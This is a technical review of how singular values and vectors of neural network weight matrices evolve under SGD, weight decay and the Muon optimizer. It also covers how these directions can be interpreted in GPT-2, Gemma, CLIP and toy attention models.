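Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, which adds random motion to the singular values. *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion* (Aarts, Lucini and Park, 2024) describes this motion using Freeman Dyson's model of the eigenvalues of a randomly changing matrix. In this model, noise in the matrix makes its eigenvalues fluctuate and repel each other, and the repulsion is stronger the closer they are. The model predicts that the final spread of the eigenvalues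 depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, not on either separately.

They tested this on a small generative model, a restricted Boltzmann machine with ten visible and ten hidden units, and trained 7500 copies for each setting. The data had four pairs of equal eigenvalues, which a perfect learner would reproduce exactly. In the trained models, noise split each pair, and the gaps followed the Wigner surmise. The average gap was proportional to the square root of the learning rate divided by the batch size, so a batch four times as large halved it. This is stronger evidence for the theory than Wigner-like gaps in an ordinary trained network, because that network's random starting matrix already has such gaps.

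Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *From SGD to Spectra*, derived an equation for each singular value of an m × n matrix:

dσₖ = [−η uₖᵀGvₖ + ηD((m − n + 1)/(2σₖ) + Σⱼ σₖ/(σₖ² − σⱼ²))] dt + √(2ηD) dβₖ

Here G is the gradient, η the learning rate, D the strength of the noise and dβₖ a random increment, and the sum runs over the other singular values. The first term is the systematic part, which makes σₖ grow if a stronger response along its pair of directions would lower the loss. The next two terms push σₖ away from zero and from its neighbours.

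Given measured gradients, the equation predicted the eight largest singular values of one MLP layer well for about 300 batches. The actual values then drifted from the prediction as a tail of large values formed. Olsen and colleagues suspect the drift comes from their assumption that the noise is equally strong in all directions, which they acknowledge is false for SGD.

They also derive a final distribution of singular values, which is a power of σ multiplied by exp(−cσ²). They describe its tails as power-law, but it falls faster than any power law. The formula considerably underpredicted the number of large singular values, so this work does not settle where heavy tails come from.

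### Weight decay and the rank of attention

Weight decay on a single matrix shrinks all its singular values by the same proportion and removes none of them. But a QK or OV matrix is a product of two factors, and weight decay applies to each factor separately, which affects the product's singular values differently.

Suppose the two factors have gains a and b along one mode, so that their product has gain σ = ab. For a given σ, the penalty on the factors, (λ/2)(a² + b²), is smallest when a = b = √σ, where it equals λσ. Summed over all modes, this minimum is λ times the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the product's singular values. Its gradient with respect to each nonzero singular value is λ, regardless of the value's size, so weak modes shrink to zero. For a single matrix with penalty (λ/2)σ², the gradient is λσ, which fades as σ shrinks.

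Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, work out both cases for a linear network. With a target of strength s, the product of two matrices ends with a singular value of s − λ, or zero if λ is larger than s. A single matrix ends with s/(1 + λ). For λ = 0.5:

| Target strength | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two matrices | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
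| Single matrix | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

The argument requires the gains of the two factors, a and b, to be equal. In the linear network without weight decay, the difference a² − b² stays constant. Weight decay makes it shrink exponentially, so the gains become nearly equal well before training ends. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that, for any differentiable loss, each minimum under the penalty on the factors is also a minimum under the nuclear-norm penalty, among matrices of the rank that the factors allow.

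Most language models use AdamW, an optimizer that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients and applies weight decay separately. The exact theorem does not cover AdamW, but experiments showed the same tendency. In language models with 125 million parameters, stronger decay on the attention weights lowered the rank of both products. With the MLP decay fixed at 0.25, some attention decay improved perplexity, from 11.63 with none to 11.52 at 0.1 and 11.58 at 0.25. In Meta's LLaMA 2 7B, the paired attention factors were nearly balanced. This shows that the penalty acts on the nuclear norm, but it does not show how much rank the penalty has removed.

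Weight decay may reduce rank only slightly at ordinary settings. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that the usual decay of 0.1 left attention products near full rank, while a decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the QK matrix. The total shrinkage also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

### AdamW and Muon

Muon, a newer optimizer, averages recent gradients into a matrix and sets all of that matrix's nonzero singular values to one before applying the update. As *Spectral Allocation* (2026) explains, this gives every singular component of the update the same coefficient, whereas plain gradient descent moves most along the strongest components.

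In the two-mode linear network, exact Muon updates would reverse the order of learning. Both modes would gain strength in each layer at the same constant rate, so the weak mode, which needs a gain of 1 per layer, would finish in about half the time the strong mode takes to gain 2. With weight decay, Muon also limits the largest singular value, σ. An update of scale η adds at most η to σ, while decay with coefficient λ removes ηλσ, so σ cannot settle above 1/λ.

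Trained models show the expected difference between Muon and AdamW. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) found more even spectra under Muon than under Adam, on which AdamW is based, throughout training and across random starts. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports higher stable rank and entropy under Muon in the query, key and value matrices of a small chat model. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) found that Muon regularized the spectra of the same three types of matrix in a LLaMA model with half a billion parameters, but AdamW did not.

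A flatter spectrum does not always improve performance. *HTMuon* (2026) compared the usual fast version of Muon, which sets the update's singular values only approximately to one, with an exact version. The approximate version reached lower perplexity in language models of 60 and 135 million parameters, apparently because it gives less weight to directions dominated by noise. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) equalized only part of each update's spectrum in image classifiers. Equalizing all but the few largest values nearly matched full Muon. When only the largest values were equalized, the network led AdamW early on but later fell behind even SGD with normalized updates. AdamW collapsed the rank of the weights but still performed well. A difference in effective rank between two models may therefore reflect their optimizers rather than how well they have learned.

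### Grokking as a test case

Some small networks memorize their training examples quickly and then, much later, suddenly begin to answer unseen examples correctly, which researchers call grokking. A standard task for studying it is modular addition, such as finding the remainder when a + b is divided by 97. Yunis and colleagues found that the improvement coincided with a fall in effective rank across all the weight matrices. Neither the improvement nor the fall in rank occurred with little training data and no weight decay.

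The coincidence does not show whether low rank causes the improvement. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) trained transformers on Dyck, a task about nested brackets, and SCAN, which turns commands into sequences of actions. On Dyck, the gap between the two largest singular values of the query matrix grew from 0.03 to as much as 1.89, but it was still small when grokking happened.

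In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) tested cause and effect with a one-layer transformer and a separate MLP with one hidden layer. Every transformer memorized its training data within 250 steps, but those that grokked reached 95% test accuracy between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The effective rank of their MLP input matrix fell fastest about 900 steps after they reached 95%, regardless of when that happened. From step 4,000 to the end of training, this effective rank fell by about 60% in transformers that grokked and by 15 to 23% in those that only memorized.

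Limiting a matrix's rank before training did not help grokking. The researchers wrote the matrix as a product AB with a small inner dimension and compared it with a full-rank product. With the transformer's MLP input matrix capped at rank 32, grokking began after 14,350 steps on average, compared with 14,100 at full rank. With a cap of 16, only three of five runs grokked. The full-rank product was a necessary baseline because writing a matrix as a product changes training even when its rank isn't limited. In the separate MLP, this change alone made grokking seven to eight times faster, so comparing against the ordinary network would have made low rank look responsible for the speedup.

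Mehendale and Chopra then asked how many directions the finished networks needed. They truncated one matrix at a time to the fewest top singular directions that preserved 99% of test accuracy, and compared the result with random subspaces of the same size:

| Matrix | Directions kept | Accuracy with top directions (%) | Accuracy with random subspace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer embedding | 7.7 of 97 | 99.74 | 1.31 |
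| Transformer MLP input | 13.0 of 128 | 99.80 | 12.49 |
| Transformer MLP output | 8.7 of 128 | 99.95 | 8.00 |
| Transformer unembedding | 8.8 of 98 | 99.86 | 6.02 |
| Separate MLP, first layer | 89.1 of 128 | 99.26 | 22.74 |

Accuracy with the top directions is high by construction, so the evidence that these particular directions carry the solution comes from the random control. The transformer needs few directions because its embedding represents numbers as waves of about four frequencies, and each frequency takes up two directions, a sine and a cosine.

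Measuring by accuracy, however, can make a matrix seem to narrow when it has not. In the separate MLP, the number of directions needed to preserve accuracy fell from 109.5 to 64.9 soon after grokking. Over the same period, the typical margin between the correct answer and the next-highest one grew from 0.105 to 0.470, so truncation could disturb the outputs far more before changing any answer. Keeping the outputs within 10% took 122 directions both before and after. By this stricter measure, the MLP had not narrowed, but the transformer had, from 27–53 directions per matrix before grokking to 8–13 at the end.

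The MLP's effective rank fell from 114 to 104 after test accuracy had reached 100%. Mehendale and Chopra traced this fall to the optimizer. When they continued training from the same point with a much lower effective learning rate, effective rank rose to about 118, and accuracy stayed at 100%.

Separate MLPs trained from different random starts also learned different singular vectors. The subspaces spanned by their top 60 input directions overlapped no more than random subspaces would, because each network favoured different frequencies. Yet one network's output layer reached 95.8% accuracy on another's hidden activations after a rotation fitted on the training inputs, compared with 1.0% without the rotation. Comparing weight directions alone would have missed this match. It was specific to the shared task, since the rotation did not help with an untrained network or one trained on multiplication.

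## What do singular vectors mean when they are read as words?

In GPT-2 medium, a singular vector on the residual-stream side of a weight matrix is a list of 1024 numbers that a human reader cannot interpret directly. In an Alignment Forum post, Beren Millidge and Sid Black (2022) used the model's unembedding to translate such vectors into words and reported that most of the leading vectors had a recognizable theme.

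### From a direction to a list of words

The method has four steps:

1. Decompose the OV matrix of an attention head, or the input or output matrix of an MLP.
2. Keep the singular vectors that lie in the residual stream. These are the input directions of an MLP input matrix and the output directions of an MLP output matrix. Both sides of an OV matrix qualify.
3. Multiply a vector by the unembedding, which gives one score per token.
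4. List the highest-scoring tokens and look for a common theme.

The third step comes from the "logit lens", a 2020 technique that applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model to see what it would predict if it stopped there. The scores have a clear meaning for a direction u written at the very end, because adding u to the last residual stream changes the token scores by exactly the unembedding times u, apart from the final normalization. If u is written in an earlier layer, the rest of the model can transform it before it reaches the output. For an input direction, the list describes what the layer detects only if the model reads and writes a concept along the same direction. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives this as the main limitation of such readings, which assume that intermediate states share a space with the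 output vocabulary.

Head 10 in layer 22 of GPT-2 medium gave these lists:

| Singular vector | Theme of the top tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Very common words |
| 2 | Writing and written things |
| 3 and 4 | Recordings and ways to record |
| 5 and 6 | Journals, newspapers and reading |
| 7 | Social media, especially Twitter |

Many heads had one broad subject like this, with a different aspect of it in each direction. Head 3 in the same layer had several unrelated subjects, including cold, water, the undead and animals. Other heads gave lists with no visible theme.

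The lowest-scoring tokens can have a theme too. For one direction in head 3, the highest-scoring tokens were fire words and the lowest-scoring were ice words. The head raises the scores of fire words and lowers those of ice words when the matching input direction is present with a positive sign, and does the reverse when the sign is negative. Millidge and Black suggested that a model can store such opposites on one direction because text is seldom about both at once, so they rarely interfere.

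### How many directions make sense?

Millidge and Black counted the readable directions by going through the top 40 in each of GPT-2 medium's 24 MLP input matrices. Checking all 960 took them about six hours. They accepted a direction if roughly 70 to 80% of its top tokens fitted one theme, and rejected it if the tokens split into several themes.

They then used GPT-3 to label the first 30 directions of the MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, medium and large. Their prompt presented the task as a verbal aptitude test and included worked examples. Most of the examples were lists with no theme, because GPT-3 otherwise tended to invent one. They used a second prompt to have GPT-3 check each proposed theme. They counted a direction as interpretable only if it passed both steps, and about 70 to 80% of the directions did.

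In all three models, the share rose with depth, from about 40–50% in the early layers to 80–90% in the late ones. In GPT-2 medium, most directions before about layer 5 seemed unreadable to the researchers. Those with a pattern often reflected grammar or spelling, such as adverbs ending in -ly, numbers or fragments of words. The low shares in the early layers could mean that these layers do not work with concepts, or that the unembedding is the wrong way to translate their directions into words.

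The first singular vector rarely had a theme. Its two ends were almost always the most and least frequent tokens. Brown, who had applied SVD to image classifiers, also found the top direction systematically less interpretable. In VGG-16, it tended to respond to a fur or hair texture that many classes share. A large singular value can therefore belong to a feature that most inputs have in common, which does little to distinguish one input from another.

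The method had much less success with QK matrices. Millidge and Black suspected that these matrices handle structure more than meaning. Some heads, for example, attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, whatever the current token is. Such a rule is not tied to particular words, so an unreadable list does not show that a QK direction is meaningless. QK singular vectors can still match features that researchers identify by other means.

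As a control, Millidge and Black applied the method to random Gaussian matrices and found no themes. This rules out the possibility that the unembedding produces coherent lists from any direction, but it doesn't show that singular vectors are better than other directions in the same trained matrix. Random mixtures of the top 30 singular vectors would be a harder test, since they would keep the subspace shaped by training but discard the SVD's particular axes. Running the GPT-3 labeller on lists from random matrices would also have measured its false-positive rate.

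The percentages depend heavily on the labeller. The threshold for the hand labels was subjective, and Millidge and Black said that they sometimes preferred GPT-3's labels to their own. GPT-3's labels were sensitive to the examples in its prompt. If one example concerned fire, GPT-3 began to label other lists as related to fire.

Hand and machine labels also disagreed about how readability changes with rank. In the hand labels, the first direction was unreadable, the middle ones were the clearest, and later ones became less clear. GPT-3 found a theme in about the same share of directions at every rank up to 30. One of the worked examples in its prompt was a list of common words and punctuation marks labelled "prepositions", so the prompt treated a list of frequent tokens as a theme. That explains the disagreement about the first direction but not about the decline at higher ranks.

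Even a coherent list of top tokens leaves out much of the singular vector. Millidge and Black built a search tool that converts a set of words into a vector and finds the singular vectors closest to it. When they entered a singular vector's own top tokens, the resulting vector had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the singular vector, so it captured about a quarter of the singular vector's squared length. The list also doesn't show which inputs activate the direction or how often, so a direction with a clear theme might hardly ever be used.

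The lists can also vary with the device and the software settings. TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, implements this method in *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter*. The tool's documentation warns that numerical instability makes results inconsistent across devices and that the library's default settings do not reproduce the original findings very well. Nearly equal singular values are one source of this instability.

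### Deleting a direction

If a singular vector represents "fire", deleting it should affect the model's prediction of that word more than other deletions do. Millidge and Black removed the fire term σuvᵀ from head 3 in layer 22 and gave the model a prompt that strongly suggested "fire" as the next word. The log-probability of "fire" fell substantially more than when they removed other terms from the head, and it rose when they removed a term they had labelled as ice.

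This edit is better evidence than the word lists because it concerns what the model does. Still, a single deletion rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, which Millidge and Black attributed to processing spread across many layers and heads. The edit shows that the direction contributes to the score of "fire" on a suitable prompt, but not that the model stores its knowledge of fire there.

### Testing the readings layer by layer

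Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, tested how well word readings predict the effect of a direction in each layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open Google model with 26 layers. They added a direction to the residual stream and recorded how the scores of all tokens changed at the end of up to eight short texts. They then calculated the rank correlation between these changes and the ones the unembedding predicts. A correlation of 1 means the reading ranks every token correctly, and 0 means it predicts nothing.

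| Layers | Correlation, MLP output directions | Correlation, attention output directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.53 |
| 6–8 | 0.07 to 0.52 | 0.29 to 0.51 |
| 9–12 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
| 13–17 | 0.14 to 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.51 |
| 18–24 | 0.35 to 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| 25 (last) | 0.91 | 0.75 |

In the first six layers, the word reading of an MLP direction is almost unrelated to the direction's effect on the output. This supports the view that the unembedding is the wrong tool for interpreting directions there, whatever those layers compute. The high value in the last layer is expected because only the final normalization and the unembedding come after that MLP. The middle layers are the most informative, with readings that are better than chance but miss much of what later layers do with the direction.

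Manvi and Tajreen also questioned whether to decompose the whole matrix. They cut each matrix into blocks of columns, usually 512 wide, decomposed each block separately, and measured how much of the layer's output on Wikipedia text lay along each direction. In the layer 12 MLP, the average was 12% for directions from blocks, 1.5% for singular vectors of the whole matrix, and almost nothing for random directions.

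The comparison favors the blocks, because some of their advantage comes from finding similar directions repeatedly. Singular vectors of the whole matrix are perpendicular, so their shares cannot add up to more than 100%. Directions from different blocks can overlap, and nine or more with an average share of 12% must overlap, because their shares total more than 100%. The result still shows that the strongest directions in a matrix need not be the ones that carry most of its output on real text.

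### Detector-effector units

*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, by Min Xue and Artur Andrzejak, describes MLP units in which a singular vector detects a pattern in the input and controls the strength of a coupled effector vector, which carries the meaning of the output.

The coupling is harder to define in an MLP than in an OV matrix because the MLP has a nonlinear function between its two matrices. Suppose an input direction produces the pattern (0.6, −0.8) across two neurons, and the nonlinear function sets negative values to zero. The output matrix then receives (0.6, 0), so only the first neuron writes to the residual stream. If the input has the opposite sign, the output matrix receives (0, 0.8), and only the second neuron writes. The same input direction therefore has two effects, depending on its sign. Other active directions also shift the neurons' values and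 can change which ones are set to zero. GPT-2 uses a smoother function, but the same problem arises. A fixed pair of input and output directions can therefore only approximate what the MLP does, and the approximation may be better for some inputs than for others.

Xue and Andrzejak's Subspace Contribution Analysis measures each unit's direct causal contribution. Across the GPT-2 family, it identified the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a second network. It is more systematic than the few hand-picked deletions in the 2022 work, and it can rank units that have no readable word list.

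The method's fidelity to the original weights is weaker evidence, because many decompositions besides the SVD add up exactly to the matrix, including one that treats each neuron separately. An exact sum therefore cannot show which decomposition matches the model's concepts. A large causal contribution cannot show this either, because a direction that mixes two features would also have one.

### Reading the heads of an image model

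CLIP, a kind of model that OpenAI introduced in 2021, learns to give an image and its caption similar vectors. This lets researchers describe image directions with whole phrases, whereas GPT-2's readings are limited to single tokens. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) decomposed the OV matrices in the last four layers of an open version of CLIP. This gave them 4096 output directions to interpret, from 16 heads per layer and 64 directions per head.

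Listing the nearest phrases can give an incomplete description. If a direction means "red apple" and the phrase list contains only "red" and "apple", the nearest match gives half the meaning. Gentile and colleagues therefore wrote each direction as a weighted sum of a few phrases from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday concepts. Their algorithm starts with the closest phrase, then repeatedly adds the phrase that best matches the unexplained part of the direction, with a bonus for similarity to the phrases already chosen. It refits the weights, which cannot be negative, after each addition and stops at a set number of phrases, often five.

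One direction in the last layer produced phrases including "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". Another, in layer 20, produced "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". The layer 20 phrases share the number two, which a reader might have missed in a list of nearest neighbours.

The researchers measured each description's fidelity by comparing the weighted sum of its phrases with the original vector, and had a language model rate its coherence. The nearest phrases formed coherent descriptions but reconstructed the vectors poorly. Without the similarity bonus, the algorithm reconstructed the vectors well but chose phrases that were less related to each other. The full method scored between the two. Its coherence scores are not independent evidence that the directions are coherent, since the algorithm favours phrases that go together.

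Two further tests do not share this weakness. When Gentile and colleagues replaced the singular vectors of the last layer with their reconstructions from phrases, classification accuracy barely fell on several image datasets. They also searched a collection of 12 million captioned images for the best matches to each singular vector, and a second model scored these images as fitting the descriptions well. Unlike a word list, the image search gives examples of what activates a singular vector. Gentile and colleagues call their method data-free, but it uses the average vector of the same image collection to correct for an offset between CLIP's image and text vectors.

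In the strongest test, Gentile and colleagues edited the model and evaluated it on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which birds appear against backgrounds that do not match their habitat, so a model that relies on the background makes mistakes. They used a language model to pick out the directions whose phrases described backgrounds or locations, then set those directions' singular values to zero. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. They also compared the edit with TextSpan, an earlier method that describes whole heads from their activity on a large set of images.

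| Version of the model | Overall accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Random directions removed | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Whole heads removed (TextSpan) | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Background directions removed | 82.7 | 70.6 |

The descriptions predicted which directions to remove, and the random control shows that removing arbitrary directions does not help. However, removing whole heads achieved nearly as much, so most of the gain does not require singular vectors. Other edits had smaller effects. Scaling directions by their relevance to a task raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 points on three sets of images. With violent and sexual content suppressed, unsafe images retrieved safe captions 40.4% of the time, up from 38.9%, while a model trained for this purpose reached 62.3%.

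The study examined only heads in the last four of CLIP's 24 layers, where much of what they write goes directly into the final image vector. Language models have this advantage only near their output. The study's success does not show that the same reading would work in CLIP's early layers.

### Reading the unembedding itself

The output singular vectors of the unembedding matrix don't need to be translated into words, because they are already lists of token scores. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) decomposes this matrix in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, using five lines of code and without running the model. In GPT-OSS-120B, the tokens listed for the first direction were punctuation and common words, and those for later directions included terms from formal specifications and software engineering. In Qwen, the tokens for several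 leading directions were Korean characters.

Miyashita measured the coherence of each list by the average cosine similarity between the unembedding rows of its top 20 tokens. This score doesn't require a human or machine judge, but it does not measure meaning. Qwen's Korean lists scored about 0.65 because the tokens share a script. Tokens at the top of a list also all have a large component along the same direction, which makes their rows more similar by construction, especially when the singular value is large. The score would need a baseline from a random matrix with the same spectrum.

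In Gemma, the top tokens for the first, fifth and sixth directions all included English words spelled with the long s, which resembles an f and which printers abandoned around 1800. The three directions are perpendicular to each other but have nearly the same top tokens, so different directions can be hard to distinguish from a short list. The code also lists only the tokens with the highest positive scores. Since the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, these tokens may come from either end of the direction, and those at the other end are not listed.

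Miyashita concludes that Gemma's training data contained a large volume of old printed books. But the tokens behind this conclusion may instead have been rare in the data. At each position in the training text, training lowers the scores of all tokens except the one that comes next. The rows of rare tokens receive few other updates, so they can drift in the same direction. The first singular vector would then separate rare tokens from common ones, as it did in GPT-2.

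Comparing models before and after instruction training is more informative. Gemma's unembedding hardly changed, while several of Qwen's directions switched from brackets and punctuation to words in various languages. Miyashita also found vocabulary in Qwen that he considered too offensive to print, both before and after this training, and concluded that the training does not remove the problem. The lists cannot support a conclusion about behaviour, because training can change what a model writes while barely changing these directions, as it did when Gemma learned to follow instructions. Miyashita did not test whether the directions make Qwen more likely to produce the offensive words, for example by removing the directions and comparing its output.

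## Why would an attention head's singular vectors match its features?

Millidge and Black found few readable word lists in QK matrices, but several later studies concluded that the singular vectors of these matrices often match features that the attention head uses. This needs explaining, because singular vectors are orthogonal by construction and features need not be. One feature could match a singular vector regardless of the others, but several can match at once only if they are nearly orthogonal to one another, and features in superposition are not.

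### The attention score as a sum

Let r be the residual-stream vector of the attending token and s that of the attended token. Apart from a constant scaling, the head's score for the pair is

score(r, s) = rᵀW_QᵀW_K s = Σₖ (r·uₖ) σₖ (vₖ·s)

An invented head with three directions shows how the three factors in each term can combine:

| Direction | r·u | σ | v·s | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
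| 1 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 30.0 |

The direction with the smallest singular value supplies almost the whole score of 29.6, because both tokens lie mostly along it.

Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, interpret each pair of singular vectors as a feature in one image patch that attends to a partner feature in another. They preferred singular vectors to the head's own query and key coordinates because those coordinates are not unique. Multiplying the query weights by any invertible matrix and undoing the change in the key weights scrambles the coordinates without changing any attention score. The singular vectors of the query-key product stay the same and are therefore a property of what the head computes. The same is true of anything else derived from the product, so this argument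 does not show that singular vectors are features.

Pan and colleagues measured the cosine between the two singular vectors of each pair in 16 vision transformers from six families, giving more weight to pairs with larger singular values. A high cosine means that tokens attend to tokens like themselves. In most of the models, the cosine was high in early layers and fell with depth. Attention followed the same trend on 2,001 photographs that each showed an odd object among similar ones, moving from objects of the same kind towards other objects and the background. In some models, including several trained without labels, attention shifted back towards similar tokens in the last layers. Pan and colleagues also found many individual pairs that linked recognizable things, such as two parts of an object. However, the trend with depth is an average over all pairs and could hold even if no single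 pair matched a feature.

### A model with known features

In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) built a small model whose features they could observe directly, to find out when singular vectors should match features. They started from the compress-and-recover network in "Toy Models of Superposition". Each feature's strength is either zero or a random number between 0 and 1. The compressed vector is the sum of the features' directions, weighted by strength, and serves as a token.

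Franco, Loughridge and Crovella added one attention head, which compares a query token with several key tokens. A table T defines the head's target attention scores. Feature i with strength fᵢ in the query and feature j with strength fⱼ in the key add Tᵢⱼfᵢfⱼ to the target score. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a multiple of the mismatch between the head's attention and the target attention. It adjusts the feature directions and the attention weights together, so either can move towards the other.

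Without the head, 20 features in 10 dimensions settled into ten pairs of opposites, one pair per dimension. The head was then trained to attend when feature 0 was in the query and feature 1 was in the key. Its QK matrix ended with a single large singular value, whose left vector matched feature 0 and whose right vector matched feature 1. In a larger run, with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to attend to 20 pairs with target values falling from 26 to 7. All 40 features matched singular vectors, and the singular values followed the order of the targets.

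The match held across changes in the number of features, the size of the head, the number of key tokens, the weighting of the two losses and the random initialization. It failed when each feature appeared in fewer than about 4% of tokens, too rarely for the model to learn the pairs. It also held with rotary position encoding, which is used in Pythia and many other language models and rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its token's position.

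In these runs, every pair had a different target value. If the targets were equal, the singular values could be equal too, and the SVD might then return mixtures of the features instead of the individual features.

### What the theorem says

Let the x's be the features that can occur in the query and the y's those that can occur in the keys, all of length one. Suppose the head should attend only when x₁ meets y₁. Define the feature covariance C_X as the sum of xxᵀ over all query features, and C_Y in the same way for the keys. Theorem 1 states that the trained QK matrix is

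W_QᵀW_K = α C_X⁻¹x₁ (C_Y⁻¹y₁)ᵀ

for some positive α. The matrix has rank one. Its left singular vector points along C_X⁻¹x₁ and its right singular vector along C_Y⁻¹y₁.

The inverse covariance turns the singular vector away from the directions of other features. For example, if two query features in a plane are x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8), then C_X has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and C_X⁻¹x₁ points along (0.8, −0.6). This vector is perpendicular to x₂, so the head can detect x₁ without responding to x₂. However, its cosine with x₁ is only 0.8, an angle of 37 degrees. A singular vector of a QK matrix is thus the direction the head uses to detect a feature, which can differ from the direction in which the model writes it. Multiplying (0.8, −0.6) by C_X gives (0.8, 0), which lies along x₁.

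If the features are spread evenly in all directions, C_X is a multiple of the identity matrix and the inverse has no effect on direction. The singular vectors then equal the features exactly, which is the paper's Corollary 1. Features can be evenly spread without all being at right angles, as with three features at 120 degrees to one another in a plane, or the toy model's ten pairs of opposites.

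The theorem proves less than its informal statement suggests. Ideally, xᵢᵀW_QᵀW_K yⱼ would be 1 for the chosen pair and 0 for all others, but with more features than dimensions, a matrix generally cannot satisfy all these conditions. The matrix in the theorem is the least-squares compromise. The proof uses it as the target and shows that a head trained to reproduce its attention must recover it. If two heads have identical attention, their scores can differ only by a constant for each query. Since the queries and the differences between keys each span the space, the two matrices must then be equal. The proof therefore builds the inverse covariance into the target and does not derive it from a head trained on the plain rule "attend when both features are present". The support for the plain rule comes from the experiments, which used the feature strengths themselves as targets.

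### Why the attended features become orthogonal

In the toy model, the two attended features ended up orthogonal to all the others, which left eight dimensions for the remaining 18 features. Franco and colleagues attribute this to the reconstruction loss, which penalizes overlap. That cannot be the whole reason, because without the head each of these features shared a dimension with a feature pointing the opposite way. The head probably adds the missing incentive, because any feature that overlaps with an attended one also disturbs the attention score.

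Their Theorem 3 covers a simplified case with two pairs of features, where the first pair already lies on singular vectors. If the second pair can work equally well for attention when it is orthogonal to the first, a penalty on overlap forces its key feature to be orthogonal to the first pair's key feature. The theorem holds the attention weights fixed, but in the full model they change too.

A run with four pairs shows the two movements alternating. The first left singular vector reached its final position around step 1500, while its feature hardly moved. The second kept shifting until about step 4000, when its feature abruptly moved as well. Features can move apart without worsening the attention loss because the singular vectors can follow them. This answers the second half of the puzzle for the toy model, where training can rearrange the features to suit the head. In a language model,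 hundreds of heads and all the MLPs use the same residual stream, and they may need different sets of features to be orthogonal.

### Uneven features

Features in real models are far from evenly spread. Franco and colleagues estimated the unevenness in GPT-2 small using a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split activations into candidate features. It had found 24,576 feature directions per layer in the 768-dimensional residual stream. Depending on the layer, the direction that these features share most carries 11 to 56 times as much of the feature covariance as the average direction. Theorem 2 bounds the mismatch for slightly uneven features, but the bound is not useful once any direction deviates from the average by more than about 11%, so the case for GPT-2 rests on experiment.

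The researchers froze the toy model's features, stretched them along one random direction, and trained only the head. Even near the top of GPT-2's range, the mean cosine between the attended features and their best-matching singular vectors stayed above 0.75. However, the toy model has only ten dimensions, so the cosine expected by chance is high. A random direction has an average cosine of about 0.61 with the nearest of ten perpendicular axes. Real features may also be uneven along many directions, while the experiment stretched only one.

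Multiplying the singular vectors by the feature covariance, as in the two-feature example, brought them much closer to the features. In a real model the feature covariance is unknown, but the covariance of recorded activations could be used instead. In the theorem's setting, where all features are equally common, the two are exactly proportional if the activation covariance is measured around the mean.

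The singular vectors of real attention heads might also align with the common direction itself instead of with any one feature, and Franco and colleagues do not rule this out. The theorem suggests otherwise, since the inverse covariance weakens common directions, but it describes a fully trained head with a single pair to detect.

### More features than dimensions

A head in GPT-2 has 64 dimensions, and nobody knows how many features it responds to. To see what happens when a head has more features than dimensions, Franco and colleagues gave a five-dimensional head between five and ten pairs to attend to. The pairs with the lowest targets mostly shared the singular vector with the smallest singular value, while each of the more important pairs had its own. The head could no longer distinguish features that shared a direction, so it could match one pair's query feature with another pair's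 key feature. Ten-dimensional heads with up to 20 pairs behaved the same way.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, saw a similar transition in a different toy task. Their heads had to find a token by matching two hidden variables, each with several independent coordinates. They computed one query-key covariance for keys that matched on one variable and another for keys that did not, then applied SVD to the difference. When the head had enough dimensions for both variables, this recovered the number of coordinates in each, and the head handled the coordinates separately. When the head had too few dimensions, the two variables mixed. All coordinates in this task mattered equally, so there was no obvious basis for which ones would share dimensions. The orderly sharing in the first toy model may therefore depend on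 its steadily declining targets.

### A prediction for real models

If singular vectors match features, and a head attends to a token because of a few features, then only a few terms of the score should be large. Franco and Crovella (2024) described this pattern, sparse attention decomposition, in GPT-2 small before the toy model existed, in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*. They used the indirect object identification task, in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For each score, they discarded the largest set of terms that added up to zero or less. Of 64 directions, usually 20 or fewer remained, and often only two or three. Unrelated text gave similarly low counts.

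The directions each head used also fitted what it does. A head that attends to the previous token used mainly one direction. A head that stops the model from repeating the wrong name used about six, and these were largely the same across 256 prompts. A head that looks for duplicate tokens used many, which is expected because checking whether two tokens are identical means comparing them in every respect. A lack of sparsity therefore doesn't prove that a head's singular vectors fail to match its features.

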